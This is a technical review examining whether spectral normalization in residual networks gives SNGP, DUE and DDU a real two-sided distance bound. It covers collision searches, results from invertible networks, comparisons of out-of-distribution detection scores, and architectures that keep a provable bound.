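The two remaining singular values are 2 and 0.5, and the third input has no effect. If nearby images differ mainly in the third input, the network merges them, although the reported minimum is 0.5. If they differ equally in the second and third inputs, the ratio of output distance to input distance is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

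It is more informative to measure how much the network stretches directions in which images actually differ. One can make k such directions perpendicular and of length 1, use them as the columns of a matrix B, and report the smallest singular value of J · B. The directions could come from differences between neighbouring images, or from known changes such as rotation or lighting. The result can be above zero only if k is at most the number of features.

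### Searching for colliding images

Smith and colleagues' Algorithm 1 searches for an image that is far from a given image x₀ but has almost the same features. It puts into practice their argument about moving through input space without changing the features.

1. Record the features y₀ = f(x₀) and nudge the image slightly. Without the nudge, the distance in step 3 would be zero and would give no usable gradient.
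2. Draw a random direction v of length 1. Restricting the draw to low or high frequencies restricts the search to coarse or fine changes.
3. Compute the gradient g of the feature distance ‖f(x) − y₀‖ with respect to the image x.
4. Remove from v the part that points along g, which leaves u = v − (⟨v, g⟩ / ⟨g, g⟩) · g, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product.
5. Move the image by η · u, where η is the step size, and return to step 2.

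A small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the feature distance nearly unchanged. Each step requires only one gradient, so this is faster than finding the null space of the Jacobian, which requires computing the whole matrix and its singular vectors. Smith and colleagues describe a null-space version in an appendix but think it takes too much computation for large feature spaces.

They ran the search on the Wide ResNets they had trained on CIFAR-10. In every case the images moved by 4.45 to 4.48. The table shows how far the features moved.

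| Coefficient c | Any change | High-frequency changes | Low-frequency changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| No normalization | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

With c = 0.9, the features moved a third farther than without normalization. Defenders of spectral normalization would expect an increase, and this one is larger than the reported spread of 0.04 to 0.06. At c = 3, the setting in DUE, the features moved only about 12% farther, and at c = 9 they moved slightly less than without normalization.

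Smith and colleagues do not compare the movement with the typical feature distance between two images, which may itself depend on c. If that distance were 9 in the network with c = 0.9 and 5 in the unnormalized one, the movements would be 10% and 13% of the typical distance. The unnormalized network would then be better for a detector, which only compares distances. Whether the distance of 4.47 in image space is large also depends on how the pixels are scaled. With pixel values from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart, so 4.47 is more than a fifth of that distance. If the program first standardizes the pixels, as is common, the typical distance is nearly 80 and 4.47 is a small change.

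The search is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the network is linear along the path, and let R be the current feature distance from y₀. Because the step avoids the gradient, it moves the features at right angles to the line from y₀, and by Pythagoras

new R² = R² + η² · ‖J·u‖²

The distance therefore grows at every step unless u lies in the null space. For steps in purely random directions, the average growth is η² · ‖J·v‖², which is almost the same because the projection removes only one of 3,072 directions. The projection helps much only if the removed direction accounts for a large part of the stretching.

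Shorter steps do not solve this. Random steps in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so n steps of size η cover a distance of about η · √n. For example, 2,000 steps of 0.1 would cover √20, which is the figure of 4.47. Halving the step size requires four times as many steps to cover the same distance, and the total growth in R² stays the same.

To the extent that the linear approximation holds, the table shows roughly how the networks respond to random noise of length 4.47, and the worst case could be far worse. Passing random noise of that length through the same networks would test this. A null-space search on a few images would probably find much smaller feature movements, because each image has at least 2,432 independent input directions in which a small change has no first-order effect on the features.

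The last column of the table shows that the features moved least for coarse changes at every coefficient, which also contradicts the frequency argument's prediction that coarse changes are the hardest to hide. Smith and colleagues conclude that the search found inputs whose feature maps violate their condition on the spectrum. Alternatively, the networks may respond less to coarse noise than to fine noise.

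Smith and colleagues enforced the condition with low-pass filters, which greatly reduced accuracy. The search could then no longer find coarse input changes that left the features nearly unchanged, but it still found fine ones.

### Changing the image without changing the output

The clearest demonstrations of collapse come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. Most researchers in this area look for tiny changes to an input that alter the network's prediction, but Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for large changes that leave the prediction the same.

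The fully invertible RevNet is an image classifier that turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can be run backwards. The first 1,000 numbers are the class scores for ImageNet, and the classifier ignores the rest. Its error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a standard ResNet-18.

The attack runs two images through the network, combines the class scores of one with the ignored numbers of the other, and runs the network backwards on the result. This produces an image that looks like the second but has exactly the class scores of the first. Jacobsen and colleagues could give almost any picture any set of scores this way. An ordinary ResNet-152 cannot be run backwards, so they used gradients to change one image until its scores approximately matched those of another, and found the same failure.

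This evidence concerns class scores, whereas SNGP, DUE and DDU use the longer feature vector from which those scores are computed. The invertible network's complete output still differs between the two images, so a detector that used all of it could detect the swap. None of the attacked classifiers used spectral normalization. But the attack shows that an extractor can keep all the information in an image and still give no protection if the output layer uses only a small part of the extractor's output.

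Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss, which rewards the scores only for predicting the label. They tested this by adding one pixel to images of handwritten digits, where the pixel's position indicated the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images, but its error rate rose to 74% when they removed the pixel, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and ignore the digit's shape. The invertible network's error rate was 57% without the pixel, and adding a loss term that penalizes class information in the ignored numbers reduced it to 35%.

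Limiting how strongly a network reacts to small changes can loosen the lower bound. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended classifiers to changes that alter an input's meaning but not the prediction. Such training tightens something like an upper bound, but it differs from spectral normalization, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

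### When inverses fail

A network that can run backwards offers a direct test of L1, because the lower constant of h is 1 divided by the Lipschitz constant of its inverse. Computers round every number, so the features contain some small error δ. Running the network backwards then gives an image whose distance from the original satisfies

reconstruction error ≤ ‖δ‖ / L1

plus the rounding error of the backward computation itself. If a rounding error of 10⁻⁶ in the features leads to a reconstruction error of 0.1, L1 can be at most 10⁻⁵.

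Behrmann and colleagues applied this test to two published models trained on CIFAR-10. Glow repeatedly multiplies half of its values by factors computed from the other half. These factors can get arbitrarily close to zero, so Glow is invertible in theory but has no positive lower bound over all inputs. Residual Flow consists of residual blocks with contractive branches and keeps the dimension constant, so the residual-block theorem applies to it. The table shows how often the reconstruction became infinite and the average error in the remaining cases.

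| Images | Glow, infinite | Glow, error | Residual Flow, infinite | Residual Flow, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0% | 0.029 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0% | 0.00006 | 0% | 0.073 |
| Places | 25% | 0.099 | 0% | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37% | 0.078 | 0% | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39% | 0.16 | 0% | 0.035 |
| Random noise, three kinds | 100% | – | 0% | 0.002 to 0.017 |

On familiar images, Glow's inverse was far more accurate than Residual Flow's, which must be approximated iteratively. On most unfamiliar images, Glow's inverse failed and Residual Flow's did not. Measuring only on the training distribution would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order for detection. Residual Flow's result also shows that the theorem can protect a network that meets its conditions.

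Behrmann and colleagues also measured the largest and smallest singular values in CIFAR-10 classifiers with equal input and output dimensions. The affine classifier resembles Glow, and the additive classifier differs from it in that its blocks add but do not multiply.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Smallest singular value | Largest singular value | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, ordinary training | 89.7% | 0.061 | 4,400 | 72,000 |
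| Affine, ordinary training | 89.1% | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1,700 | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Affine, penalty on stretching in both directions | 89.5% | 0.096 | 15 | 160 |
| Affine, small density-modelling term in the loss | 89.7% | 0.035 | 77 | 2,200 |

The penalty in the third row estimates local stretching by moving an input a small distance and comparing the outputs, and does the same for the inverse. It raised the smallest singular value by more than ten orders of magnitude and barely changed accuracy. These values are local, so the classifiers could still behave worse at other inputs.

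Accuracy thus does not reveal a collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives a smaller example, in which two networks separated two crescent-shaped groups of points with about 99% accuracy. A plot of their features showed that the plain network gave both groups strongly correlated features, while the network with an added distance-based layer separated the groups' features better.

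### A test that caught faulty code

Even a network with proven bounds needs to be measured, because the code may not do what the proof assumes. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach et al., 2024) reports tests, in its technical appendix, of several layers that should never increase a distance. One of them, ECO, builds convolutions that should be orthogonal and therefore preserve every distance exactly.

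Their test uses the batch activation variance, the average squared distance between a layer's outputs and their mean over a batch. A layer f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 cannot increase this variance. Each output is no farther from f applied to the mean input than the corresponding input is from the mean input, so the outputs' average squared distance from that point is at most the input variance. Their average squared distance from their own mean is no larger, because the mean is the point that minimizes it.

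In the released ECO code, the variance rose from layer to layer. Prach and colleagues then ran power iteration on the trained layers and found norms other than 1. Power iteration never overestimates a norm, so a result above 1 proves a violation. They left ECO out of their main comparison and noted that they had observed the failure with their own architecture. A layer that stretches distances is not orthogonal, so orthogonality can no longer support the claim that the layer never shrinks them.

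The same quantity gives a quick check on both bounds of a whole feature extractor. The variance of a batch equals half the average squared distance over all pairs in it. If R is the variance of the features divided by the variance of the inputs, √R must therefore lie between L1 and L2. For example, if the variance falls from 400 to 4, √R is 0.1, so L1 cannot be above 0.1. A high R is not evidence against collapse, because a batch in which most distances are preserved can still contain a pair that collides.

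### The missing measurement for SNGP, DUE and DDU

A search found no studies that measure both bounds of SNGP, DUE or DDU as released. The closest is the study by Smith and colleagues, which uses modified Wide ResNets. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the gains of batch normalization layers in ordinary Wide ResNets, but these gains describe stretching in individual layers.

Recent work mostly assumes the lower bound. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) puts a spectrally normalized output module on a vision transformer. It acknowledges that this limits only the module's upper constant, and assumes that pre-training keeps the transformer from collapsing. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) derives a bound on calibration error for bi-Lipschitz functions and says that spectral normalization can control the constants. That function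 appears to be a single confidence value, and by the theorem on dimension, no such function of two or more input variables can be bi-Lipschitz on the full input space. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* measures neural collapse on training images, which gives only indirect evidence about unfamiliar ones.

An ordinary research group could make the missing measurement. It would run the original code with the original settings in inference mode and take the features exactly as they enter the output layer. For SNGP, that is after the random projection and layer normalization.

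1. Compute an upper bound for the Lipschitz constant of each branch, using norms that cannot be too low and merging each batch normalization layer with a neighbouring convolution where possible. If a bound is below 1, the block with that branch preserves distances, provided its skip connection is an identity.
2. Compute feature distances for many pairs of familiar images, and for pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. Report the whole distribution of ratios, including the lowest 1% and 0.1%, because a single minimum depends on the number of pairs.
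3. Express these distances in the units that the output layer uses. For the Gaussian processes in SNGP and DUE, this is the distance over which similarity fades. For DDU, it is the spread of each Gaussian.
4. At a few hundred images, compute the full Jacobian. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 this takes 640 gradient computations, one per feature. Report the nonzero singular values and the stretching along differences between real images.
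5. Start from unfamiliar images and search for changes that bring their features as close as possible to those of a training image, while keeping the two images a fixed distance apart. Compare the result with the ordinary feature distance between neighbouring training images, and with the effect of random noise of the same length.

Each step needs networks trained at the published coefficient, at a coefficient below 1, and without spectral normalization, with several random seeds for each. The unnormalized networks matter most. If their features keep unfamiliar images as far from the training data as the normalized networks' features do, relative to the distances between familiar images, then spectral normalization is not what prevents collapse.

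## Does uncertainty estimation suffer when the guarantee fails?

Networks that break the conditions of the residual-block theorem still detect unfamiliar images well in the usual tests, but there is little evidence that spectral normalization is the reason. Most experiments that seem to show its benefit also change the architecture or the output layer, and researchers who varied only its strength in image networks mostly found no benefit.

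### Scores in the usual test

In the usual test, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10 and measure how well its uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues ran this test on DUE. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, ran it on DDU and added two sets of unfamiliar photographs that look more like CIFAR-10 than SVHN does. The table gives the AUROCs, all for 28-layer Wide ResNets.

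| Method | SVHN, van Amersfoort and colleagues | SVHN, Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DUE | 0.958 | – | – | – |
| DDU | – | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

In the DUE comparison, the standard network ranks 6.8% of random pairs incorrectly, and DUE reduces this to 4.2%. DUE's lead of 0.026 is nearly three times its standard error over five runs, but SNGP's lead of 0.008 could easily be due to chance. The standard network scores 0.012 higher in one paper than in the other with the same architecture and datasets, so differences of about 0.01 between papers mean little.

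In the other columns, SNGP beats the standard network on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet but not on SVHN. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 instead, SNGP was worse than the standard network at detecting Tiny ImageNet (0.789 against 0.815).

Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute DUE's lead over SNGP to the output layer. SNGP's output layer is a linear model over random cosine functions, with a fixed number of weights. Enough training data determines every weight precisely, so the model's uncertainty shrinks even where there is no data. In a one-dimensional example, SNGP's uncertainty between the clusters of training points was wide after training on 1,000 points and very narrow after a million, while DUE's stayed about the same. A feature extractor that preserved every distance would not prevent SNGP's uncertainty from shrinking in this way.

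DDU's lead over the standard network could come from spectral normalization, from small changes to the ResNet, or from scoring inputs by feature density instead of the entropy of the class probabilities (how evenly they are spread). The comparison has no row for feature density without spectral normalization, so it can't show which change helped. Accuracy was nearly the same with spectral normalization (95.97%) as without it (95.98%).

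Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether DUQ (an earlier method that scores inputs by their distance from class centres) and SNGP succeed mainly because of a well-regularized feature space. Their results suggest that the methods' more complex output layers are unnecessary, but they are not evidence that the regularization is needed. The paper also cites Smith and colleagues to support the claim that spectral normalization leads to the bi-Lipschitz property, although Smith and colleagues prove that a network that reduces dimension cannot have this property.

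### The ablation that changed the architecture

To measure how much what they call a bi-Lipschitz constraint contributes to DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues compared feature extractors with and without it. They used two output layers, one from GPDNN and one from SV-DKL, which both put a Gaussian process on a neural network.

| Output layer | VGG-19, no spectral normalization | Wide ResNet with spectral normalization |
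|---|---|---|
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |

They conclude that constraints on the feature extractor are "crucial" for good uncertainty. But besides lacking skip connections, VGG-19 has fewer layers, pools differently, and was about two percentage points less accurate. Any of these differences could account for some or all of the gap.

Isolating the effect of spectral normalization would have required a Wide ResNet with the same output layer but no spectral normalization. The standard network in the first table comes closest, but it has an ordinary output layer. It scores 0.932, compared with 0.876 for VGG-19. If a Gaussian process on the same unnormalized network also scored 0.932, the change of architecture would account for about two thirds of the gap in the GPDNN row, and spectral normalization would account for at most the remaining 0.026.

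The SV-DKL result for VGG-19 is no better than chance, with a reported error of only 0.001. A detector produces such a score when it gives nearly every image the same uncertainty. Feature collapse could cause this, but so could a fault in the output layer, such as features that fall outside the grid of SV-DKL's reference points.

Other demonstrations also use baselines without skip connections. In the two-dimensional plots for DUE, the network that fails has no skip connections, and the one that succeeds has both skip connections and spectral normalization. Mukhoti and colleagues compare a spectrally normalized ResNet-18 with VGG-16 and LeNet, an early convolutional network. The feature densities of digits and clothing overlap in VGG-16 and LeNet but not in the ResNet. All of these results could have occurred even if spectral normalization had no effect.

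### Varying only the coefficient

Smith and colleagues test this more directly by training the same architecture at six coefficients and without normalization. The table shows the AUROC for three pairs of datasets. The first dataset in each pair is the familiar one.

| Coefficient c | FashionMNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.988 ± 0.002 | 0.935 ± 0.028 | 0.869 ± 0.008 |
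| 0.95 | 0.985 ± 0.005 | 0.917 ± 0.011 | 0.868 ± 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.987 ± 0.004 | 0.933 ± 0.026 | 0.873 ± 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.979 ± 0.012 | 0.941 ± 0.007 | 0.897 ± 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.930 ± 0.025 | 0.892 ± 0.005 |
| 9 | 0.981 ± 0.010 | 0.923 ± 0.022 | 0.897 ± 0.003 |
| No normalization | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.956 ± 0.016 | 0.902 ± 0.006 |

Networks without normalization had the highest average score on both CIFAR-10 pairs. On SVHN, the differences are within the variation between training runs, so the ranking may be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, networks with coefficients below 1 scored about 0.03 lower than networks without normalization, a difference well outside that variation. Networks with c = 3, the value used in DUE, did not clearly differ from those without normalization.

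Lower accuracy may explain part of the deficit. The networks with c below 1 were about one percentage point less accurate on CIFAR-10, and a weaker classifier may also be worse at detecting photographs that belong to none of its classes. At c = 3, accuracy was slightly higher than without normalization, but detection was no better.

On FashionMNIST, by contrast, the detector scored about 0.005 higher at c = 0.9 than without normalization, even though the classifier was less accurate. If the ± values are standard deviations over 25 training runs, as seems likely, this small gain is probably real. It is the only sign in these results that a coefficient small enough for the theorem to apply improves detection.

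When Smith and colleagues searched these CIFAR-10 networks for collisions, features moved farthest at the smallest coefficients. Across the seven settings, the correlation between this movement and the AUROC on CIFAR-100 is −0.92, whereas it should be positive if resistance to collapse is what makes detection work. The accuracy difference contributes to this correlation, and the movements are not adjusted for the overall scale of the features, but greater movement in that search clearly did not predict better detection.

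Smith and colleagues also used modified Wide ResNets, not the networks of DUE and SNGP, and they do not name the uncertainty score used to compute these AUROCs. If it was the entropy of the class probabilities, the results show how spectral normalization affects a classifier's confidence in its class predictions, and a detector based on feature distances might respond differently.

In Liu and colleagues' controlled comparison on BERT, normalization improved the results, but the theorem's lower bound can't explain the gain because it requires a skip connection, which the normalized pooler lacks.

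*Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (Willette, Lee and colleagues, 2021) also compares classifiers with and without spectral normalization. These classifiers learn new classes from one or five examples. On classes they had not seen, their calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, differed by less than one percentage point in all six settings, and most of the differences were smaller than the reported spread.

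### Does stronger regularization give better uncertainty?

If these methods work because of spectral normalization, applying more of it should improve them, at least up to a point. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They trained networks on MNIST at various regularization strengths, then rotated the test digits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. Accuracy falls as the digits rotate, and a good uncertainty score should be highest for the digits the network gets wrong.

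To measure this, Postels and colleagues sort the predictions from most to least certain and calculate the accuracy of the most certain ones. They rescale the result so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. They call this property calibration, although it concerns only the ranking of predictions, not whether the stated probabilities are right.

The table shows how the calibration score correlates with regularization strength. DUQ penalizes input gradients that are too large or too small instead of using spectral normalization. MIR trains a second network to reconstruct the image from the features, and has no distance constraint.

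| Method | Regularization | Correlation of values | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Reconstruction | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Postels and colleagues conclude that regularization strength in the distance-based methods does not correlate strongly with calibration or detection. This is wrong for DUQ, where a stronger penalty correlated strongly with worse calibration. For DDU and SNGP the sign is ambiguous, because a smaller coefficient means stronger normalization and it isn't clear whether they correlated calibration with the coefficient or with the strength. On either reading, strengthening the same kind of normalization is associated with better calibration in one method and worse calibration in the other. Their search covered only 11 coefficients,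 so a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 in magnitude to be distinguishable from chance.

For detecting unfamiliar images, they give only scatter plots, with no correlation coefficients. They report seeing a relationship for MIR and dropout, but not for the methods that constrain distances.

The design also makes this weak evidence about the theorem. The network is a plain stack of three 100-unit layers, described without skip connections, and its first layer reduces 784 pixel values to 100 numbers. The coefficients ranged from 1 to 15, so none was below 1. The experiment therefore compares different upper limits on stretching in networks that had no lower limit at any setting.

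The experiment resembles how people choose the coefficient in practice. Postels and colleagues selected each method's regularization by its loss on held-out familiar data, which gave c = 6 or 7 for SNGP and DDU. For DUQ, the best penalty weight was zero on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which removes the distance constraint. Loss on familiar data doesn't measure whether unfamiliar inputs collapse, so selecting on it favours weak constraints.

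### Recognizing errors on changed images

Postels and colleagues also tested larger networks on CIFAR images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, and on street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, where they gradually lowered the sun and increased the rain. The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. A system that refers cases to a person depends on this separation.

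| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| Dropout, several passes | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |

SNGP beats the standard network on the corrupted images and roughly equals it on the street scenes. DDU is worse than the standard network throughout, and on the street scenes its score is slightly worse than random.

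DDU's density score is meant to find unfamiliar inputs, and DDU uses the entropy of the class probabilities to find ambiguous ones. A network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly, so low density need not mean an error. This is a fair defence of DDU as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it also means that density alone is a poor basis for deciding which predictions to trust.

DDU's detection scores also fell sharply in this replication. Postels and colleagues obtained 0.663 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while Mukhoti and colleagues report 0.979. Postels and colleagues also reduced the features to 100 dimensions and used a different ResNet, and their classifier was 88.4% accurate, compared with 96.0% for Mukhoti and colleagues. It's unclear which of these differences caused the drop, but spectral normalization did not prevent it.

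These experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and mostly use convolutional networks trained from scratch on small images, so their scores may not apply to detectors built on large pre-trained networks. More recent work is divided on whether the normalization is needed. The *probly* library still applies it in SNGP, while the work on probabilistic skip connections omits it.

### Rival explanations

It is still unclear why residual networks can detect unfamiliar images at all without a guarantee, and why normalization seems to help in some experiments. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

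Smith and colleagues suggest that the networks preserve coarse (low-frequency) differences between images even when they lose fine ones. Their CIFAR-10 networks passed the test for this both with and without normalization, so the idea could explain why residual networks work in general, but not why normalization would improve them. A sharper test would use hybrid images that combine the coarse content of a CIFAR-10 photograph with the fine detail of a house number, or the reverse. If detection depends on coarse content, the detector should accept the hybrids with coarse content from CIFAR-10 and flag the others.

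Skip connections alone may explain good detection, because training might rarely produce a branch that cancels the difference they pass along, even without a limit on the branch's size. The good results of the unnormalized Wide ResNets and the poor result of VGG-19 fit this explanation. Researchers could test it by removing only the skip connections from a Wide ResNet, then training the original and modified networks with and without spectral normalization. If the explanation is right, removing the skip connections should hurt detection, and normalization should make little difference in either network.

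Spectral normalization might help through the upper bound alone, by making the network smoother. If a network stretches small differences less, new photographs of familiar things stay closer to the training photographs in feature space, so the detector raises fewer false alarms. The AUROC then rises even if unfamiliar images are no farther away than before. This would explain why normalizing BERT's pooler helped, but not why the CIFAR-10 networks didn't benefit. The AUROC can't distinguish smoothness from protection against collapse, because it depends only on how the two groups rank against each other. Researchers could instead measure both groups' distances from the training data, in units of the distance between class centres. Familiar test images should move closer if smoothness explains the gain, and unfamiliar ones should move farther away if protection against collapse does.

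Uncertainty estimates may score well on ordinary benchmarks because the test sets lack the images that expose the failure. A network with fewer features than input dimensions must map some different images to the same features, but those images may never appear in a test set. Nobody chose the house-number photographs in SVHN to have features like those of CIFAR-10 images. If this explanation is right, the estimates should still fail on images optimized to have nearly the same features as familiar ones. A worst-case search would test this by looking for small changes to SVHN images that bring their features close to those of a CIFAR-10 image. If it finds them, the network collapses some directions near real images, and the ordinary benchmark misses them.

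Postels and colleagues suspect that regularization strength matters little because Euclidean distance between images is not meaningful. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose typical photographs each lie at a distance of 14 from a uniform grey image, in unrelated directions. Two of them are then about 14 · √2 ≈ 20 apart, so the grey image is closer to a typical training photograph than another photograph is. A network that preserved pixel distances exactly would therefore make the grey image look more familiar than a new photograph.

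House-number images are often smooth, with a few strokes on a plain background, so preserving pixel distance might not help separate them from CIFAR-10 either. Researchers could test this by measuring how well raw-pixel distance to the nearest training image separates each pair of datasets. If spectral normalization helps because it preserves pixel distance, it should improve detection most on the pairs that raw pixels already separate well. If its benefit is unrelated to this separation, something else must explain it.

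### Referring uncertain cases to a person

Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that if DUE underestimates its uncertainty, a system may automate a decision that it should have referred to an expert. They believe this risk is smaller than with other models, but they recommend evaluating it in each application.

DUE's medical results are encouraging on average. In a harder version of the treatment task, where the test cases differ more from the training data, referring half the cases at random left an error of 1.63 on the rest, while referring the half with the highest DUE uncertainty left an error of 1.05. An ensemble of five networks improved from 1.74 to 1.19 in the same comparison. But the small residual network used for this task came closer to meeting the theorem's conditions than the image networks did, so its success is not evidence that referral would work as well with a Wide ResNet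 at c = 3.

Averages also hide which cases the system fails to refer. Consider two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.958:

- In detector A, 4.2% of familiar images look more uncertain than every unfamiliar one, and all other familiar images look less uncertain. The system can catch every unfamiliar image by referring all of them plus 4.2% of the familiar ones.
- In detector B, 4.2% of unfamiliar images look more certain than every familiar one, and all other unfamiliar images look less certain. The system can catch these 4.2% only by referring every case it receives.

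Feature collapse can place an unfamiliar input in the middle of a familiar class, where it receives low uncertainty. Lowering the referral threshold doesn't help with such inputs. The share of wrong predictions that the system keeps, measured at the referral rate it will use in practice, is more useful than the AUROC.

A detector's miss rate is an average over the test inputs. A detector that misses 4% of house numbers may miss every image of some other kind. If a hospital installs a new scanner and the network merges its images with familiar ones, the system may report low uncertainty and accept all of them without warning. The same can happen if someone deliberately alters an input to avoid referral.

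A hospital can partly protect itself by having a person review a random sample of the cases that the system did not refer. Random selection works even when the uncertainty score is wrong. If the reviewer finds no errors in 300 of these cases, the error rate among all unreferred cases is below 1% with 95% confidence, as long as the mix of incoming cases stays the same. This bound applies to the average error rate, but not to the error rate for a rare kind of patient who may not appear in the sample.

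## Which architectures keep a provable two-sided bound?

A feature extractor keeps a positive lower bound if no step on its main path merges inputs and no branch can cancel its skip connection. Several designs meet both requirements, but experiments with them mostly use images of 32×32 pixels or smaller. Image classifiers built from them also tend to pool features at the end, which removes the bound.

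### Invertible residual networks

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (*Invertible Residual Networks*, 2018) built classifiers called i-ResNets that meet the conditions of the residual-block theorem up to the final pooling. They kept the norm of every convolution in a branch at or below a coefficient c < 1, estimating the norm by power iteration on the true convolution operator. Because power iteration can underestimate the norm, they checked the trained networks with the exact Fourier method and found every norm below 1. They replaced batch normalization with a learned scale and shift for each channel (ActNorm) before each block.

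To halve the resolution without losing any numbers, i-ResNets rearrange pixels into channels, a step they take from *i-RevNet* (2018), an earlier invertible network. For example, take a 4×4 image with one channel:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

The layer cuts the image into four 2×2 blocks and collects the pixels by their position in the block. This gives four channels of 2×2 pixels:

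| Channel | Position in each block | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | 1, 3 | 9, 11 |
| 2 | Top right | 2, 4 | 10, 12 |
| 3 | Bottom left | 5, 7 | 13, 15 |
| 4 | Bottom right | 6, 8 | 14, 16 |

Ordinary decimation would keep only channel 1. The rearrangement keeps all 16 numbers, so it preserves every distance exactly. Each channel alone is still aliased, but the four together determine the image.

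The number of channels quadruples each time the height and width halve. For CIFAR-10, Behrmann and colleagues first add 13 channels of zeros to the three colour channels, which also preserves distances. The feature maps then go from 32×32×16 to 16×16×64 and 8×8×256, so every stage has 16,384 numbers. Without the extra channels, accuracy fell by about 2%.

The next table lists their accuracies alongside the theorem's bounds. Each branch has three convolutions, so its Lipschitz constant is at most c³. The bounds are for 39 blocks, as in the architecture description, although the main text gives 54. They leave out ActNorm, whose smallest scales would multiply the lower bound and whose largest would multiply the upper bound.

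| Coefficient c | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Lower bound L1 | Upper bound L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 93.3% | 76.0% | None | None |
| 0.9 | 93.2% | 75.4% | 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 0.7 | 93.1% | 74.0% | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 99,000 |
| 0.5 | 91.3% | 70.6% | 0.005 | 99 |

At c = 0.9 the networks lose almost no accuracy, but the bound is too weak to use. At c = 0.5 the ratio L2/L1 falls to about 18,000, and accuracy falls by 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CIFAR-100. Even this ratio is too large to guarantee that a detector ranks real images correctly. Spectral normalization also lengthened a training step on 128 images from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

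A network can be invertible without contractive branches. *i-RevNet* builds on additive coupling, which splits the features into two halves and adds a function of one half to the other:

(x₁, x₂) becomes (x₁, x₂ + F(x₁))

An i-RevNet block can be inverted by subtracting F(x₁), whatever F is. If F has Lipschitz constant K, the block's lower constant is at least 2/(K + √(K² + 4)), which is positive for every finite K. For K = 9, the maximum for two convolutions with c = 3, this bound is 0.11, while the residual-block theorem gives −8. Over twelve such blocks, the bound falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹², which is still positive but of little use. Behrmann and colleagues report an error of 5.6% for an i-RevNet on CIFAR-10, close to the 5.5% of an ordinary ResNet. *i-RevNet* puts no limit on F, so K can be large.

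### Orthogonal convolutions

A convolution preserves the length of every input if its full matrix T satisfies TᵀT = I, where I is the identity matrix. This is possible only if the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs. At stride s, it therefore needs at least s² times as many output channels as input channels. The stride-2 layers of the Wide ResNet only double the channels, so they do not meet this condition.

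The word "orthogonal" also covers layers with fewer outputs than inputs, which satisfy TTᵀ = I rather than TᵀT = I. Such a layer never stretches a distance, but it maps some distinct inputs to the same output. Someone who needs a lower bound therefore has to check the channel counts as well as the layer's name.

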